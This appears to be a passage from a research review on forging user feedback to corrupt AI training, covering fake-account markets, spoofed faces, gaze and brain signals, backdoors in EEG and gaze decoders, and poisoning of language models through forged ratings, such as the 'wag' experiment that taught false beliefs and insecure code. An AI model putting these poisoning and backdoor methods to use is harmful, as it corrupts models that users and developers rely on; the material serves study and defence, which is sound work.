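The report gives two different figures for TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in the table. The text also groups TikTok with Instagram as one of the weaker performers, which fits only the higher figure, since 68.13% would put it ahead of VKontakte. One figure is probably a typing error, but it isn't clear from the report which one.

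On average, platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This is an unweighted average of the seven platforms' rates, not the share of all 30,011 accounts that platforms removed. Bluesky was new to the test in 2025, but leaving it out barely changes the average, so the other platforms improved as a group. The improvement was very uneven, with TikTok at 4%.

Deleting a fake account doesn't necessarily remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but kept most of their engagement, and Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts but kept all the engagement.

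User reports led to few removals. After five weeks the team reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. X and VKontakte removed only 2.5% and 2%, perhaps because their own systems had already caught the accounts easiest to identify. Only TikTok discussed the results with the team. It removed the fake activity from a sample of posts the researchers shared, but left similar activity on the other posts.

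The team also ran ads from fake accounts on five platforms and bought fake comments for the ads. The ads drew 206,234 views and 200 likes, which the team expected to come from ordinary users. After 72 hours, Instagram showed 340% of the comments ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. Facebook's result is mildly reassuring for Meta's ad-writing model, which learned from click-through rates on Facebook. But the team didn't buy clicks, which may be easier to fake than comments.

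The total cost of the operation is unclear. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the total for the ordinary posts in one place and for the advertising test in another. Their breakdown of the advertising test, €130 for the ads and €121 for the comments, adds up to €251, so the figure probably belongs there and the cost of the ordinary posts is unclear. The report also lists ten cryptocurrency payments, one to each seller, worth about $230 in total, but doesn't divide them between the two tests. The two tests have nearly the same number of fake comments, 17,553 and 17,442, which could be a coincidence or could mean that the same comments were counted twice. Even if the team spent €252 on each test, the whole operation cost about €500, excluding the researchers' time.

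### What a higher price says about a platform's checks

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that a high account price partly reflects a platform's efforts to block fake accounts. This makes sense, because a seller who loses many accounts during registration has to charge more for the rest. VKontakte fits the pattern, with the most expensive accounts and the highest removal rate. But an account cost only 1.3 cents on X, which removed 82% of the fake accounts, and 7.2 cents on TikTok, which removed 4%.

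Registration and later removal are separate obstacles, and the market price mostly reflects the first. A rough way to combine them is to divide the price by the share of accounts that survive:

price per surviving account = market price / (1 − share removed)

For X this gives 1.3 / 0.18, or 7.2 cents, and for TikTok 7.2 / 0.96, or 7.5 cents, so the two cost about the same on this measure. Facebook comes to 14 cents and VKontakte to about €18. The exact values mean little, because the accounts that delivered the engagement may differ from the ones on general sale. An attacker who needs an account only for an afternoon can ignore the later removals and pay the lower price.

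The price of the engagement itself seems to track how much of it a platform removes a little more closely. A package of likes, comments, views and followers cost the most on X, which removed the largest share of fake engagement, and the least on Bluesky, which removed none. Facebook was an exception, because the price of fake engagement there fell while the platform removed more than before.

Prices also depend on things a platform doesn't control, such as local regulation and demand. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps show an account's phone number, so someone who wants to influence voters in a country needs numbers from that country. The researchers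 found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where accounts registered in any country can be used.

A high price for verifying a fake account is weak evidence that a platform's checks are good, unless the comparison accounts for other influences on price, such as the cost of SIM cards. If the price rose for one platform in a country but not for others, the cost of SIM cards could not explain the difference, and stricter checks would be a more plausible cause. A rise across all platforms would suggest a national cause, such as the United Kingdom's 2025 law against SIM farms.

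The price of fake engagement depends more on its type than on the platform. Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026) collected advertised prices from two shops in August. A thousand views cost between $1.40 and $6.70 depending on the platform, a thousand likes roughly $10 to $25, and a thousand comments $93 to $287. Buyers can find much cheaper offers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues calculate that €10 could buy 156,000 views on X, or about €0.06 per thousand. COTSI's *Methodology* cites the centre's test from 2022 and 2023, in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments, so a comment cost 50 times as much as a like.

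### Fake listeners for AI-generated songs

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used fake accounts to collect streaming royalties from 2017 to 2024. Streaming services pay out a share of their revenue in proportion to each song's plays, so every false play diverts money from other musicians. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment, describes how he paid people in the United States and abroad to register accounts under invented names, then used software to play his songs continuously from those accounts.

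In October 2017 he worked out the income in an email to himself. His 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 in total. At half a cent per play, that would bring in $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts. Too many plays of one song attracted attention, so from 2018 he obtained hundreds of thousands of songs from the head of an AI music company and spread the plays across them.

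Smith's royalties far exceeded what he paid for the accounts. In February 2024 he claimed over 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about $3 per thousand plays. Between 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million of the proceeds into debit cards to pay for the accounts. If that covered all 4 billion plays, the accounts cost about $0.33 per thousand. This estimate leaves out computing, labour and his partners' share.

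He also kept going for years after companies became suspicious. A distributor questioned one of his songs in March 2018 and planned to remove his music that October, and a streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019, but he denied everything. The organisation that collects songwriters' royalties halted his payments only in the spring of 2023. That April, bots played his songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music, nearly nine times as many plays as Taylor Swift's whole catalogue received, according to *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs* from Tom's Hardware.

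In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network. This was less than the $10 million in the indictment. On 6 October, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. In *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, Cooke (2026) calls this the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

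### From bought likes to forged chatbot feedback

Of the parts of the fake-engagement trade, the supply of accounts applies most directly to AI feedback. COTSI lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer phone verifications. But according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer requires phone verification to open an account or use ChatGPT, and asks for it only when someone creates their first API key. The price of a phone number therefore does little to protect ChatGPT's ratings, although OpenAI may have other checks.

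Buying the reactions themselves would be harder, because nobody outside the company can count them. Someone who orders 1,000 likes can watch the number under the post go up. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is private, so a seller could take the money and do nothing. Even where customers can check, shops often fall short. Sergeeva (2025), in *Fake Likes, Real Risks*, describes a study of 881 shops aimed at the European Union that found major gaps between what they promised and what they delivered. An attacker would probably do better to buy accounts and operate them directly. (Votes on public model leaderboards are closer to likes in this respect, since anyone can see the rankings.)

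Because only the company can read its feedback log, attackers also have difficulty learning from their mistakes. Smith could see his royalties and noticed when a heavily played song was taken down, but someone forging chatbot feedback may never find out whether the company discarded it. For the same reason, outside researchers can't repeat the NATO centre's experiment on chatbot feedback.

Faking a reaction to a chatbot takes more work than faking a like, which needs only one click on a post the buyer has chosen. The attacker has to hold a conversation and get the chatbot to produce an answer worth rewarding. Of the fake engagement already for sale, comments probably take the most similar effort, and they cost roughly 5 to 30 cents each. Using a language model could lower the cost, but the attacker would still have to pay for accounts and stay within the chatbot's usage limits.

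Most of these reactions may never reach the training data. Let c be the cost of producing one false reaction, k the share that gets through the company's filters, and s the share of the remaining reactions that the company uses for training. Then

cost per false reaction in the training data = c / (k × s).

Suppose a false reaction costs 10 cents to produce and half of them get through the filters. If the company trains on everything that remains, each false reaction in the data costs 20 cents, so 1,000 of them, enough to make up 1% of the hearts in Meta's training set, cost $200. If the company trains on only one in a hundred of the remaining reactions, getting 1,000 false ones into the data costs $20,000. Only the 10-cent figure has any basis in market prices, but these estimates suggest that cost alone would not stop a company or government from trying.

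Late detection is a bigger problem for a model than for a social network. VKontakte could still have deleted the likes from its banned accounts, and the totals would have dropped at once. Deleting a forged reaction from a log does not change a model that has already learned from it, so the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a company that took four weeks to find the fake accounts would have released more than 130 versions in that time.

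Smith also had a financial incentive, because each thousand plays earned several times what the accounts cost. Someone who fakes heart reactions earns nothing from them, so the attacker must value the change in the model enough to pay for it, without knowing beforehand whether the model will change.

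## How faces, gaze, mouse movement and brain signals can be faked

Fake accounts sold today can click a heart button, but they don't supply facial expressions. If a company trained a model on its users' expressions, gaze or brain activity, a forger would have to give the sensor something to record or bypass it. Mouse movement is easier to fake because software can move a pointer without a person.

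### Where false data can enter

When a camera films someone reading a chatbot's answer, software finds the face in each video frame and reduces it to a list of numbers called a feature vector. These numbers might describe the corners of the mouth, the eyebrows and the angle of the head. The software may run on the company's servers or on the user's device.

False data can enter this path at four points. The person can act, showing the camera a real face with an expression that doesn't match their opinion. In a presentation attack, the forger shows a real sensor something fake, such as a mask or a replayed video. In an injection attack, the forger feeds false data into the software in place of the sensor's output. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes two ways to do this with software that the computer treats as a camera. The software can supply prepared pictures or video, or it can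 film a real person and swap the face before passing the video on. Finally, if the user's device calculates the features, the forger can alter the numbers without needing a picture.

A product that resists masks and screens may still accept injected video. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, note that the international standard for testing presentation attacks does not cover injection through a virtual camera.

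Much of the research on these attacks assumes an attacker who wants to impersonate somebody, hide from a system, or interfere with another person's signal. Forging feedback is easier, because forgers control their own face, device and account, and usually want the system to record something ordinary, like a smile.

### Acting

Acting takes no technical skill and no access beyond a normal account. It may also produce a clearer signal than an honest reaction, since the network was four or five percentage points more accurate on the museum visitors who exaggerated for Mario than on the others.

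That difference is larger than it looks. If a system combines reactions by Bayes' rule and reads each one correctly with probability p, the average evidence it gets from one reaction is

(2p − 1) × ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logarithm is the weight of a single reading, and 2p − 1 is the margin by which correct readings outnumber wrong ones. Without the leaderboard, the network was 66% accurate for the other visitors and 70% accurate for those who exaggerated, which gives 0.21 and 0.34. With the leaderboard, it was 73% and 78% accurate, which gives 0.46 and 0.71. In both cases, a reaction from a visitor who exaggerated carries between 1.5 and 1.6 times as much evidence as one from another visitor. These visitors exaggerated opinions they really held, so a paid actor might do better or worse.

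Some expression recognisers are trained on acted expressions. KDEF, a widely used data set, consists of photographs of people who posed each emotion on request. A recogniser trained on such pictures learns to label a posed smile as happiness, so a person can fool it just by posing a smile.

An attacker could also get misleading reactions without anyone faking them, by changing what people want. Cui and colleagues paid their observers more when the simulated taxi did well. An attacker could instead pay observers more when it crashed, and their smiles at the crashes would then be genuine. This isn't strictly spoofing, because the reactions are real, and no test of the face or the camera would find anything wrong, but the taxi would still learn the wrong behavior.

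One actor can't pose as a thousand users if the company compares faces across accounts. A company that keeps only expression features, perhaps for privacy, might not notice that the accounts share a face.

### Synthetic faces and automatic reactions

Face-synthesis research often separates a person's identity from what the face is doing. A typical 3D face model takes three sets of numbers:

face = model(shape, expression, pose)

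Shape is the person's features, expression is the movement of the mouth, eyes and brows, and pose is the position of the head. Changing the expression while keeping the shape fixed makes the same person smile or frown. A live face swap has a similar effect. One person, the driver, sits in front of a camera, and the software shows another person's face with the driver's expression and pose.

Firc and colleagues tested live face swaps in 108 sessions with six people. The participants appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and as one of 24 other people in the remaining 72. The researchers used publicly available software and a consumer graphics card, and they say a single public photo is enough to start such a swap.

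The researchers scored every session with a deepfake detector that had not been trained on either of the two face-swap tools. When participants sat still, a randomly chosen fake session scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 99% when participants made a series of requested movements. Turning the head seemed to help most, while asking for an expression, such as a smile or raised eyebrows, gave no clear improvement over sitting still. The figure was only 64% for smiles made with one of the tools, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion.

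A feedback channel would mostly record people sitting still and occasionally smiling, so the 88% is probably a better guide than the 99%. The 88% figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 82% to 96%, and all six participants came from the same broad ethnic group.

A live swap lets one driver appear as many users, but the driver still has to smile at the right moment. The driver's eyes may also reveal the fake. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) proposes a detector for video calls that estimates where on the screen the fake face is looking. A chatbot company would also know what was on the user's screen, and could check whether the eyes ever followed the answer.

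Without the driver, software has to decide when and how to react. Researchers have built something close to this for virtual listeners, which nod and smile while a person talks. *Facial Expression Generation Aligned with Human Preference for Natural Dyadic Interaction* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model with seven billion parameters. The system takes video of the speaker and the text of their speech, and outputs a sequence of numbers for the listener's expression and head pose.

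The team first trained the model to imitate real listeners. It then had the model generate four reactions to each clip, and annotators scored these and the real listener's reaction for empathy, appropriateness, engagement and naturalness. Finally, the team used the best and worst reaction in each group for preference tuning. When 25 students and graduates rated the results from 1 to 5, the average score rose from 3.3 before this tuning to 4.5 after it for naturalness, and from 3.2 to 4.5 for appropriateness.

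The raters compared the system only with other software, so a score of 4.5 doesn't mean they would have mistaken it for a person. The generated reactions were also less varied than real ones, with a diversity score of 1.25 on one data set compared with 1.73 for real listeners. Chen and colleagues trained the system to react appropriately. A forger's task is arguably simpler, since it only requires showing a pleased reaction to certain answers at the right time, whether or not they deserve it. The study is good evidence that software can produce plausible reactions with nobody in front of a camera.

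This system outputs numbers similar to those an expression-based reward model takes as input. Cui and colleagues' network, for instance, used head position and facial muscle activation. If a feedback channel accepted such features from the user's device, a forger could send invented numbers without rendering a face.

### Small image changes that mislead recognisers

An attacker can also alter the image slightly, without changing the expression, so that software misreads it. Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Lie to Me*, did this with Instagram-style photo filters to protect people from unwanted emotion tracking. They took 80 photographs that a recogniser had classified correctly and searched for a combination of three to five filters for each one. The search used only the recogniser's answers and required no knowledge of its internal workings. The filtered photographs fooled the recogniser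 more than 90% of the time in every test, and 96% of the time in the best one.

Other recognisers have also been fooled. *epsilon-Mesh Attack* (2024) reports that slightly shifting points along the surface of the face in 3D scans fooled two expression-recognition models, with success rates of 99.72% and 97.06%. In *SRED*, a thesis about emotion detection in cars, images crafted to fool one model cut the accuracy of a similarly trained model from 74.11% to 7.77%. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare the images without access to the target model.

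These high success rates don't measure how often a forger would get the result they want, because any wrong answer counts as a success. If a recogniser mistakes happiness for fear, the training data get noisier, but the forger hasn't faked approval. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) cites earlier work in which a patch on the image made a recogniser read anger as happiness, which is closer to what a forger needs.

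The changes in all three experiments were also digital, so a forger would have to inject the altered picture into the software. Anyone who can do that could inject a picture of somebody smiling instead, which would be simpler and also convince a human reviewer.

An adversarial pattern shown to a real camera has to work despite changes in lighting, distance and angle. There appears to be no published test of this against an expression recogniser, and the nearest evidence comes from systems that identify people by their faces. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), researchers painted computer-designed patterns on the faces of 20 people and photographed them in five poses and at two distances. The pattern that had worked best in simulation also worked best on real faces, but it didn't always change the recogniser's decision. Several participants reported that they could no longer unlock their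 phones with their faces. Each pattern took five to ten minutes to paint, so it would be much easier to fake an expression by smiling.

### Gaze and mouse movement

Software that estimates gaze from a webcam is open to similar attacks. In *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered photographs to make the software output a gaze direction they had chosen. They attacked four neural networks, with full access to each. For three of the networks, the average estimate was between 0.6 and 3.2 degrees from the chosen direction, and for the fourth it was about 37 degrees away. In these tests, each pixel could change by up to 64 steps out of 255, which can be visible. For the most vulnerable network, a limit of 4 steps was enough to bring the estimate within 1.3 degrees of the chosen direction.

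A different attack has worked through a real webcam. In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a gaze model, which is a hidden response that the model learns from poisoned examples and gives only when it meets a particular trigger. They added a white square to some of the faces in the training data and labelled them all as looking in one fixed direction. In the physical test, where the trigger was a piece of white tape on the face, four people followed a red square around the corners of a monitor with and without the tape. The model's estimates were less than 2 degrees from the fixed direction on average when people wore the tape, wherever they were looking, and 10 to 19 degrees away when they didn't, as they should have been.

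The attacker must either tamper with the training data or supply the finished model. Du and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often rely on public data sets and models from strangers, and they warn that a backdoor could fake people's interest in advertisements. But someone who wants to fake interest in an answer doesn't need a backdoor, because they can just look at the answer. The backdoor would also imitate reading poorly, since a reader's eyes move along the lines and the backdoor reports a single direction.

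A backdoor could do more damage if other people triggered it. Du and colleagues suggest that glasses or a face mask could serve as the trigger. If a feedback channel used a model with such a backdoor, honest users who happened to wear the right glasses would unknowingly send false gaze data, and the attacker would need no accounts.

Mouse movement can be faked because the user controls the browser, which sends the website a list of pointer positions and times. A forger can move the mouse by hand, have a script move the pointer, or edit the list. Gaze can be faked in a similar way if the browser converts the webcam video into coordinates before sending anything, because a forger can then make up coordinates without filming anyone's eyes.

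How realistic a faked movement has to be depends on what the company records. Crude, mechanical movement can produce a believable total for simple features such as reading time, which the mouse-and-gaze experiment used. If the company keeps the full path of the movement, it could also check the curves, pauses and corrections, so a forger would have to imitate those too.

Time limits a script less than it limits a person. If the company's server measures how long a page stays open, a script has to wait as long as a reader would, but one computer can keep many pages open at once.

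### Brain signals

Researchers have tested poisoning more thoroughly on brain signals than on faces. Three studies from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China used EEG datasets, including one whose signals closely match the error signals in the robot experiments. For that dataset, sixteen people spelled words with a brain-controlled keyboard and saw after each letter whether the computer had picked the right one. Each recording is labeled "good feedback" or "bad feedback", and a decoder learns to tell them apart.

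Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, added a small, regular pulse to some recordings and labelled all the altered recordings as good feedback. A decoder trained on the data learned to treat the pulse as a sign of good feedback. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Active Poisoning*, used the same kind of pulse and assumed that the attacker publishes a poisoned data set for other developers to download. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, replaced the pulse with a filter that slightly mixes signals from different electrodes.

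The table shows results for EEGNet, a decoder that all three teams attacked. Success means the decoder classified a recording of bad feedback as good once the recording contained the trigger.

| Trigger | Share of data poisoned | Success with a clean decoder | Success with a poisoned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse, medium height | 10% | 5% | 77% |
| Pulse, greater height | 10% | 9% | 91% |
| Filter, decoder trained on other people | 5% | 21% | 92% |
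| Filter, decoder trained on the same person | 5% | 9% | 46% |
| Pulse in a shared data set, random recordings | 5% | 1.5% | 78% |
| Pulse in a shared data set, selected recordings | 5% | 1.5% | 94% |

The pulses aren't directly comparable, because the one in the shared data set was as high as the signal's own typical variation, while the one in the 2020 study was only 20% or 30% as high. This may be why half as much poisoned data worked about as well there. Even less was enough on other kinds of brain signal. On recordings of people looking out for a particular image, the pulse had a success rate of 80% with 1% of the data poisoned. The filter's success rate was about 50% with 1% poisoned and about 90% with 4%.

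The poisoned decoders looked normal in ordinary tests. In the 2020 study, EEGNet's accuracy on recordings without the pulse was about 65% whether or not its training data had been poisoned.

Training a decoder on one person's own recordings roughly halved the filter's success, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of data. Each person had 340 recordings, and the team used 80% of them for training, so poisoning 5% of the training data meant only about 14 poisoned examples. A decoder trained on the 15 other people would have had about 255. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter here as well as their share.

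The choice of which recordings to poison also made a large difference, especially against a smaller decoder. The pulse succeeded against that decoder 38% of the time with random selection and 78% with the best selection. The smaller decoder was harder to attack, and Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because a small network has less capacity to memorise the trigger.

A robot trained with one of these decoders would receive approval for a mistake whenever the trigger appeared. But the attacker would have to tamper with the decoder's training data and then add the trigger to someone's signal while the robot is learning. The three studies did both steps on stored recordings rather than through a live headset. Meng and colleagues argue that adding the trigger live is feasible because the pulse resembles common electrical interference and doesn't have to start at an exact moment.

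People who control their own headset's software wouldn't need a backdoor, since they could replace the live signal with an old recording of a satisfied person's brain activity. As with gaze, the backdoor is mainly useful for corrupting other people's signals.

The 2024 filter study also tested an attack that doesn't involve poisoning. A filter designed against EEGNet lowered the model's accuracy from 66% to 48%, no better than guessing, on people whose data it had not trained on. This would deprive a robot of useful feedback but would not teach it anything in particular.

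### Cost, access and scale

The forgeries differ most in what the attacker must control and in how much work each additional reaction takes.

| Forgery | Access needed | Main cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | An ordinary account | A person's time | One reaction at a time per person |
| Live face swap | The video entering the software | A graphics card and a driver's time | Many faces, but a driver for every session |
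| Automatic reactions as video | The video entering the software | Building the system, then computing | Limited by hardware |
| False features or coordinates | The software on the user's device | Learning the data format once | Limited mainly by accounts |
| Backdoor in the decoder or gaze model | Its training data, and a way to add the trigger | Getting access | Every signal with the trigger |

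Acting seems at first to be the cheapest option, and deepfakes seem to matter mainly because they remove the need for people. A rough calculation supports the first idea for small attacks. Suppose a worker earns $3.60 an hour and takes 20 seconds to look at an answer and react. That makes 180 reactions an hour at 2 cents each, so 1,000 cost $20. An automatic system might cost $2,000 to set up and 0.2 cents per reaction to run. Both need the same accounts, so the automatic system becomes cheaper after

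2,000 / (0.02 − 0.002) ≈ 111,000 reactions.

These prices are invented, but the pattern should hold for any realistic ones. An attacker would hire people to fake a few thousand reactions but would automate the work to fake millions.

If the system accepts features or coordinates from the user's device, sending false numbers is easier than acting. It takes some work to set up, though probably much less than generating convincing video, and each additional reaction takes almost no effort. Developers have a good reason to process video on the device, because it keeps recordings of people's faces off the company's servers, but it also makes reactions easier to fake.

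A live face swap can give an attacker more faces, but a person still has to make the expressions. Replacing people entirely also requires generating the reactions automatically. If the user's device calculates features from the video and sends only those to the company, an attacker can fake the reactions automatically without a deepfake. Deepfakes would be most useful against a company that receives the video itself and checks that the faces differ, when the attacker wants more reactions than actors can supply.

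### The untested step

Nobody appears to have published the complete attack, in which faked faces enter a feedback channel, a model trains on them, and its behaviour changes as the forger intended. The closest experiment with faces is *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025). It replaced some of the genuine faces in a spoofing detector's training data with altered ones that looked the same to the eye. The detector then accepted one particular fake as a live person, while its overall accuracy hardly fell. This shows that poisoned face images can corrupt a model, but the model was trained to detect fake faces rather than to recognise whether people were pleased.

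Sayyafzadeh and colleagues list "emotion poisoning attacks" as a phase of their method, but they say their patches are meant to evade identity recognition. The EEG studies poisoned a decoder of good and bad feedback. Its output is very close to a reward signal, but no robot learned from it.

The threat from faked expressions is therefore inferred from separate results. People can exaggerate their expressions in ways that make them easier for software to recognize, live face swaps and generated reactions look plausible, and models can learn a little from faces. It is unknown whether a minority of false expressions would outweigh the honest ones.

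Repeating the taxi experiment with some observers paid to smile at crashes would be a fairly cheap test. If acted reactions carry about 1.6 times as much evidence as honest ones, as the Mario data suggest, the two would cancel out when roughly two in five reactions were acted. If they cancelled out at a much lower share, expression-based training would be more fragile than this simple model implies.

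## How forged feedback changes a language model

Nobody has shown that faked expressions can change a chatbot, but researchers have tested forged ratings. In the most relevant experiment, the attacker could only type prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. The researchers trained the model on those ratings without a separate reward model. Two common methods do this, and their formulas help explain what a false rating can and cannot do.

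### Training directly on ratings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without a reward model if they treat changes in the language model's own probabilities as the reward:

r(x, y) = ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. So r starts at 0 for every answer. If training makes an answer twice as likely, its r rises to 0.69.

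The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is for one pair

L = −ln σ(β [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]).

The user preferred answer y_w (the winner) to answer y_l (the loser). The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and using it here gives the same Bradley-Terry formula that Meta used for its ad texts. The constant β controls how far the model drifts from the reference model. With a high β, a small change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which makes winners more likely relative to losers.

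Most users rate one answer at a time and never see a second. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted the idea to single ratings. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A later paper on preference tuning, *SLIME* (2026), gives the loss for one rated answer as

liked: L = λ_D [1 − σ(β [r(x, y) − z₀])]

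disliked: L = λ_U σ(β [r(x, y) − z₀]).

The reference point z₀ is the average r of the answers the model would currently give to the prompt. To lower the loss, training raises the r of a liked answer above z₀ and pushes the r of a disliked answer below it. λ_D and λ_U are the weights the developer gives to desirable and undesirable answers.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer liked answers. KTO therefore suits a company that has many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few comparisons. It also makes forgery easier, because one false thumbs-up is a complete training example under KTO, while DPO needs a second answer to the same prompt. If a company has ten disliked answers for every liked one and balances them by setting λ_D, the weight on liked answers, to ten times λ_U,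 the weight on disliked ones, a forged like counts ten times as much as a forged dislike.

The two losses also differ in how they weight a forgery that honest data contradict. As the model moves away from the forgery, DPO gives it more weight and KTO gives it less. Under DPO, the push from one pair is proportional to σ(−d), where d is β times the difference in r. This is 0.5 at the start of training, rises to 0.95 if the model has moved well away from the forged preference (d = −3), and falls to 0.05 once the model has adopted it (d = 3). Under KTO, d is β times the gap between r and z₀, and the push is proportional to σ(d) × [1 − σ(d)]. This is 0.25 at the start and about 0.05 at both d = −3 and d = 3. The experiment with forged user ratings found KTO easier to poison, although this difference in weighting suggests that DPO should be.

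### Earlier attacks with more access

Studies from 2023 and 2024 had already shown that false preferences can change a model, but their attackers had more access than a user does. In RLHFPoison, an annotator flips the labels on some comparisons, and the model learns to write noticeably longer answers, according to the summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025). In their work on universal jailbreak backdoors, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the preference data so that a secret trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that this attack failed when the attacker controlled less than about 5% of the data.

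Best-of-Venom and PoisonBench, both from 2024, typically assume that the attacker controls the question, the text of the answers and the preference between them. PoisonBench found a log-linear relationship between the amount of poisoned preference data and its effect. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, then doubling the share from 1% to 2% adds as much as doubling it from 5% to 10%, and the earliest forged examples do the most damage.

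*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who lacks most of this access. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer.

### The wag

Hillel and colleagues, from MIT and IBM Research, invented an animal called the wag and tried to train a model to treat it as real. The attacker needs to upvote an answer that describes wags as real, but a model with no information about them is unlikely to write one. If the attacker told the model to repeat the claim, it would do so every time, and the upvote would have almost no effect because training can't make an answer more likely when it is already certain. So the team had the model choose at random between the claim and a denial, and rewarded the claim whenever it came up.

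A simplified model with only two possible answers shows why a random choice works best. Let p be the probability of the false answer. The attacker can upvote it only when it appears, which happens in a share p of the attempts. Each upvote then shifts the model's preference in proportion to 1 − p, the room that is left for the probability to rise. The average effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

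p × (1 − p).

The average effect is about 0.05 if the false answer appears 5% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. Downvoting the true answer has the same average effect, because that answer appears with probability 1 − p and each downvote shifts the preference in proportion to p. Hillel and colleagues also explain the attack by saying they select prompts for which r is near zero. But r is zero for every answer before training begins, so it can't distinguish useful prompts from useless ones.

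Models followed the instruction well enough. GPT-5, which the team used only for this check, gave the false answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the main model in the experiments, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. If p is the rate of false answers, p × (1 − p) is highest at 50%, and all three models reach at least 87% of that maximum.

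The team then mixed forged examples with ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained Zephyr with KTO. Most tests used 2,000 examples, 200 of them forged. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a false statement and a sound one, while in the open-ended tests it wrote its own answer for GPT-4o to judge.

| Subject | Forged examples | Ordinary examples | Type of question | False or insecure answers after training |
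|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wag, random choice only | 200 | 1,800 | Multiple choice | 51% |
| Wag, random choice plus the target question | 200 | 1,800 | Multiple choice | 65% |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | Multiple choice | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Open-ended | 60% |

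After the attack, the model chose the false statement about wags 65% of the time, up from 5%, and the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. The financial claims were plausible headlines about real institutions, such as a sudden rise in interest rates. Their rate started higher because small models readily make things up about such subjects, so its rise is less striking.

A model that guessed between two options would be wrong half the time, so the 51% for wags means the model went from strongly favouring the true answer to favouring neither. Only the 65% shows a preference for the false answer. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from about 63% to about 60%, so the training did not simply damage its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

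The insecure code is the most worrying result. The forged ratings led the model to write programs that connect to a website without checking its security certificate, which would let somebody intercept the data. Programmers sometimes turn this check off on purpose, so the model had presumably already seen both versions many times, and the ratings only changed which one it wrote by default.

In its abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, *LLM Hypnosis* attributes such changes to "a single unprivileged user". One person could certainly give 200 ratings, but it is much less certain that they would have the same effect in a commercial product.

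### Where the attack failed or went untested

The attack mostly failed on open questions such as "What is a wag?", which people ask chatbots far more often than they ask them to choose between two statements. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them forged. In every combination, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 forged examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a company's feedback.

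Preference tuning could teach the model the false claim. When the team put the plain question and the false answer directly into the training data, as an insider could, 200 examples out of 2,000 were enough to make the model repeat the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. The user's attack fell short because the model learned to prefer the claim when asked to choose at random, and little of that preference carried over to the ordinary question.

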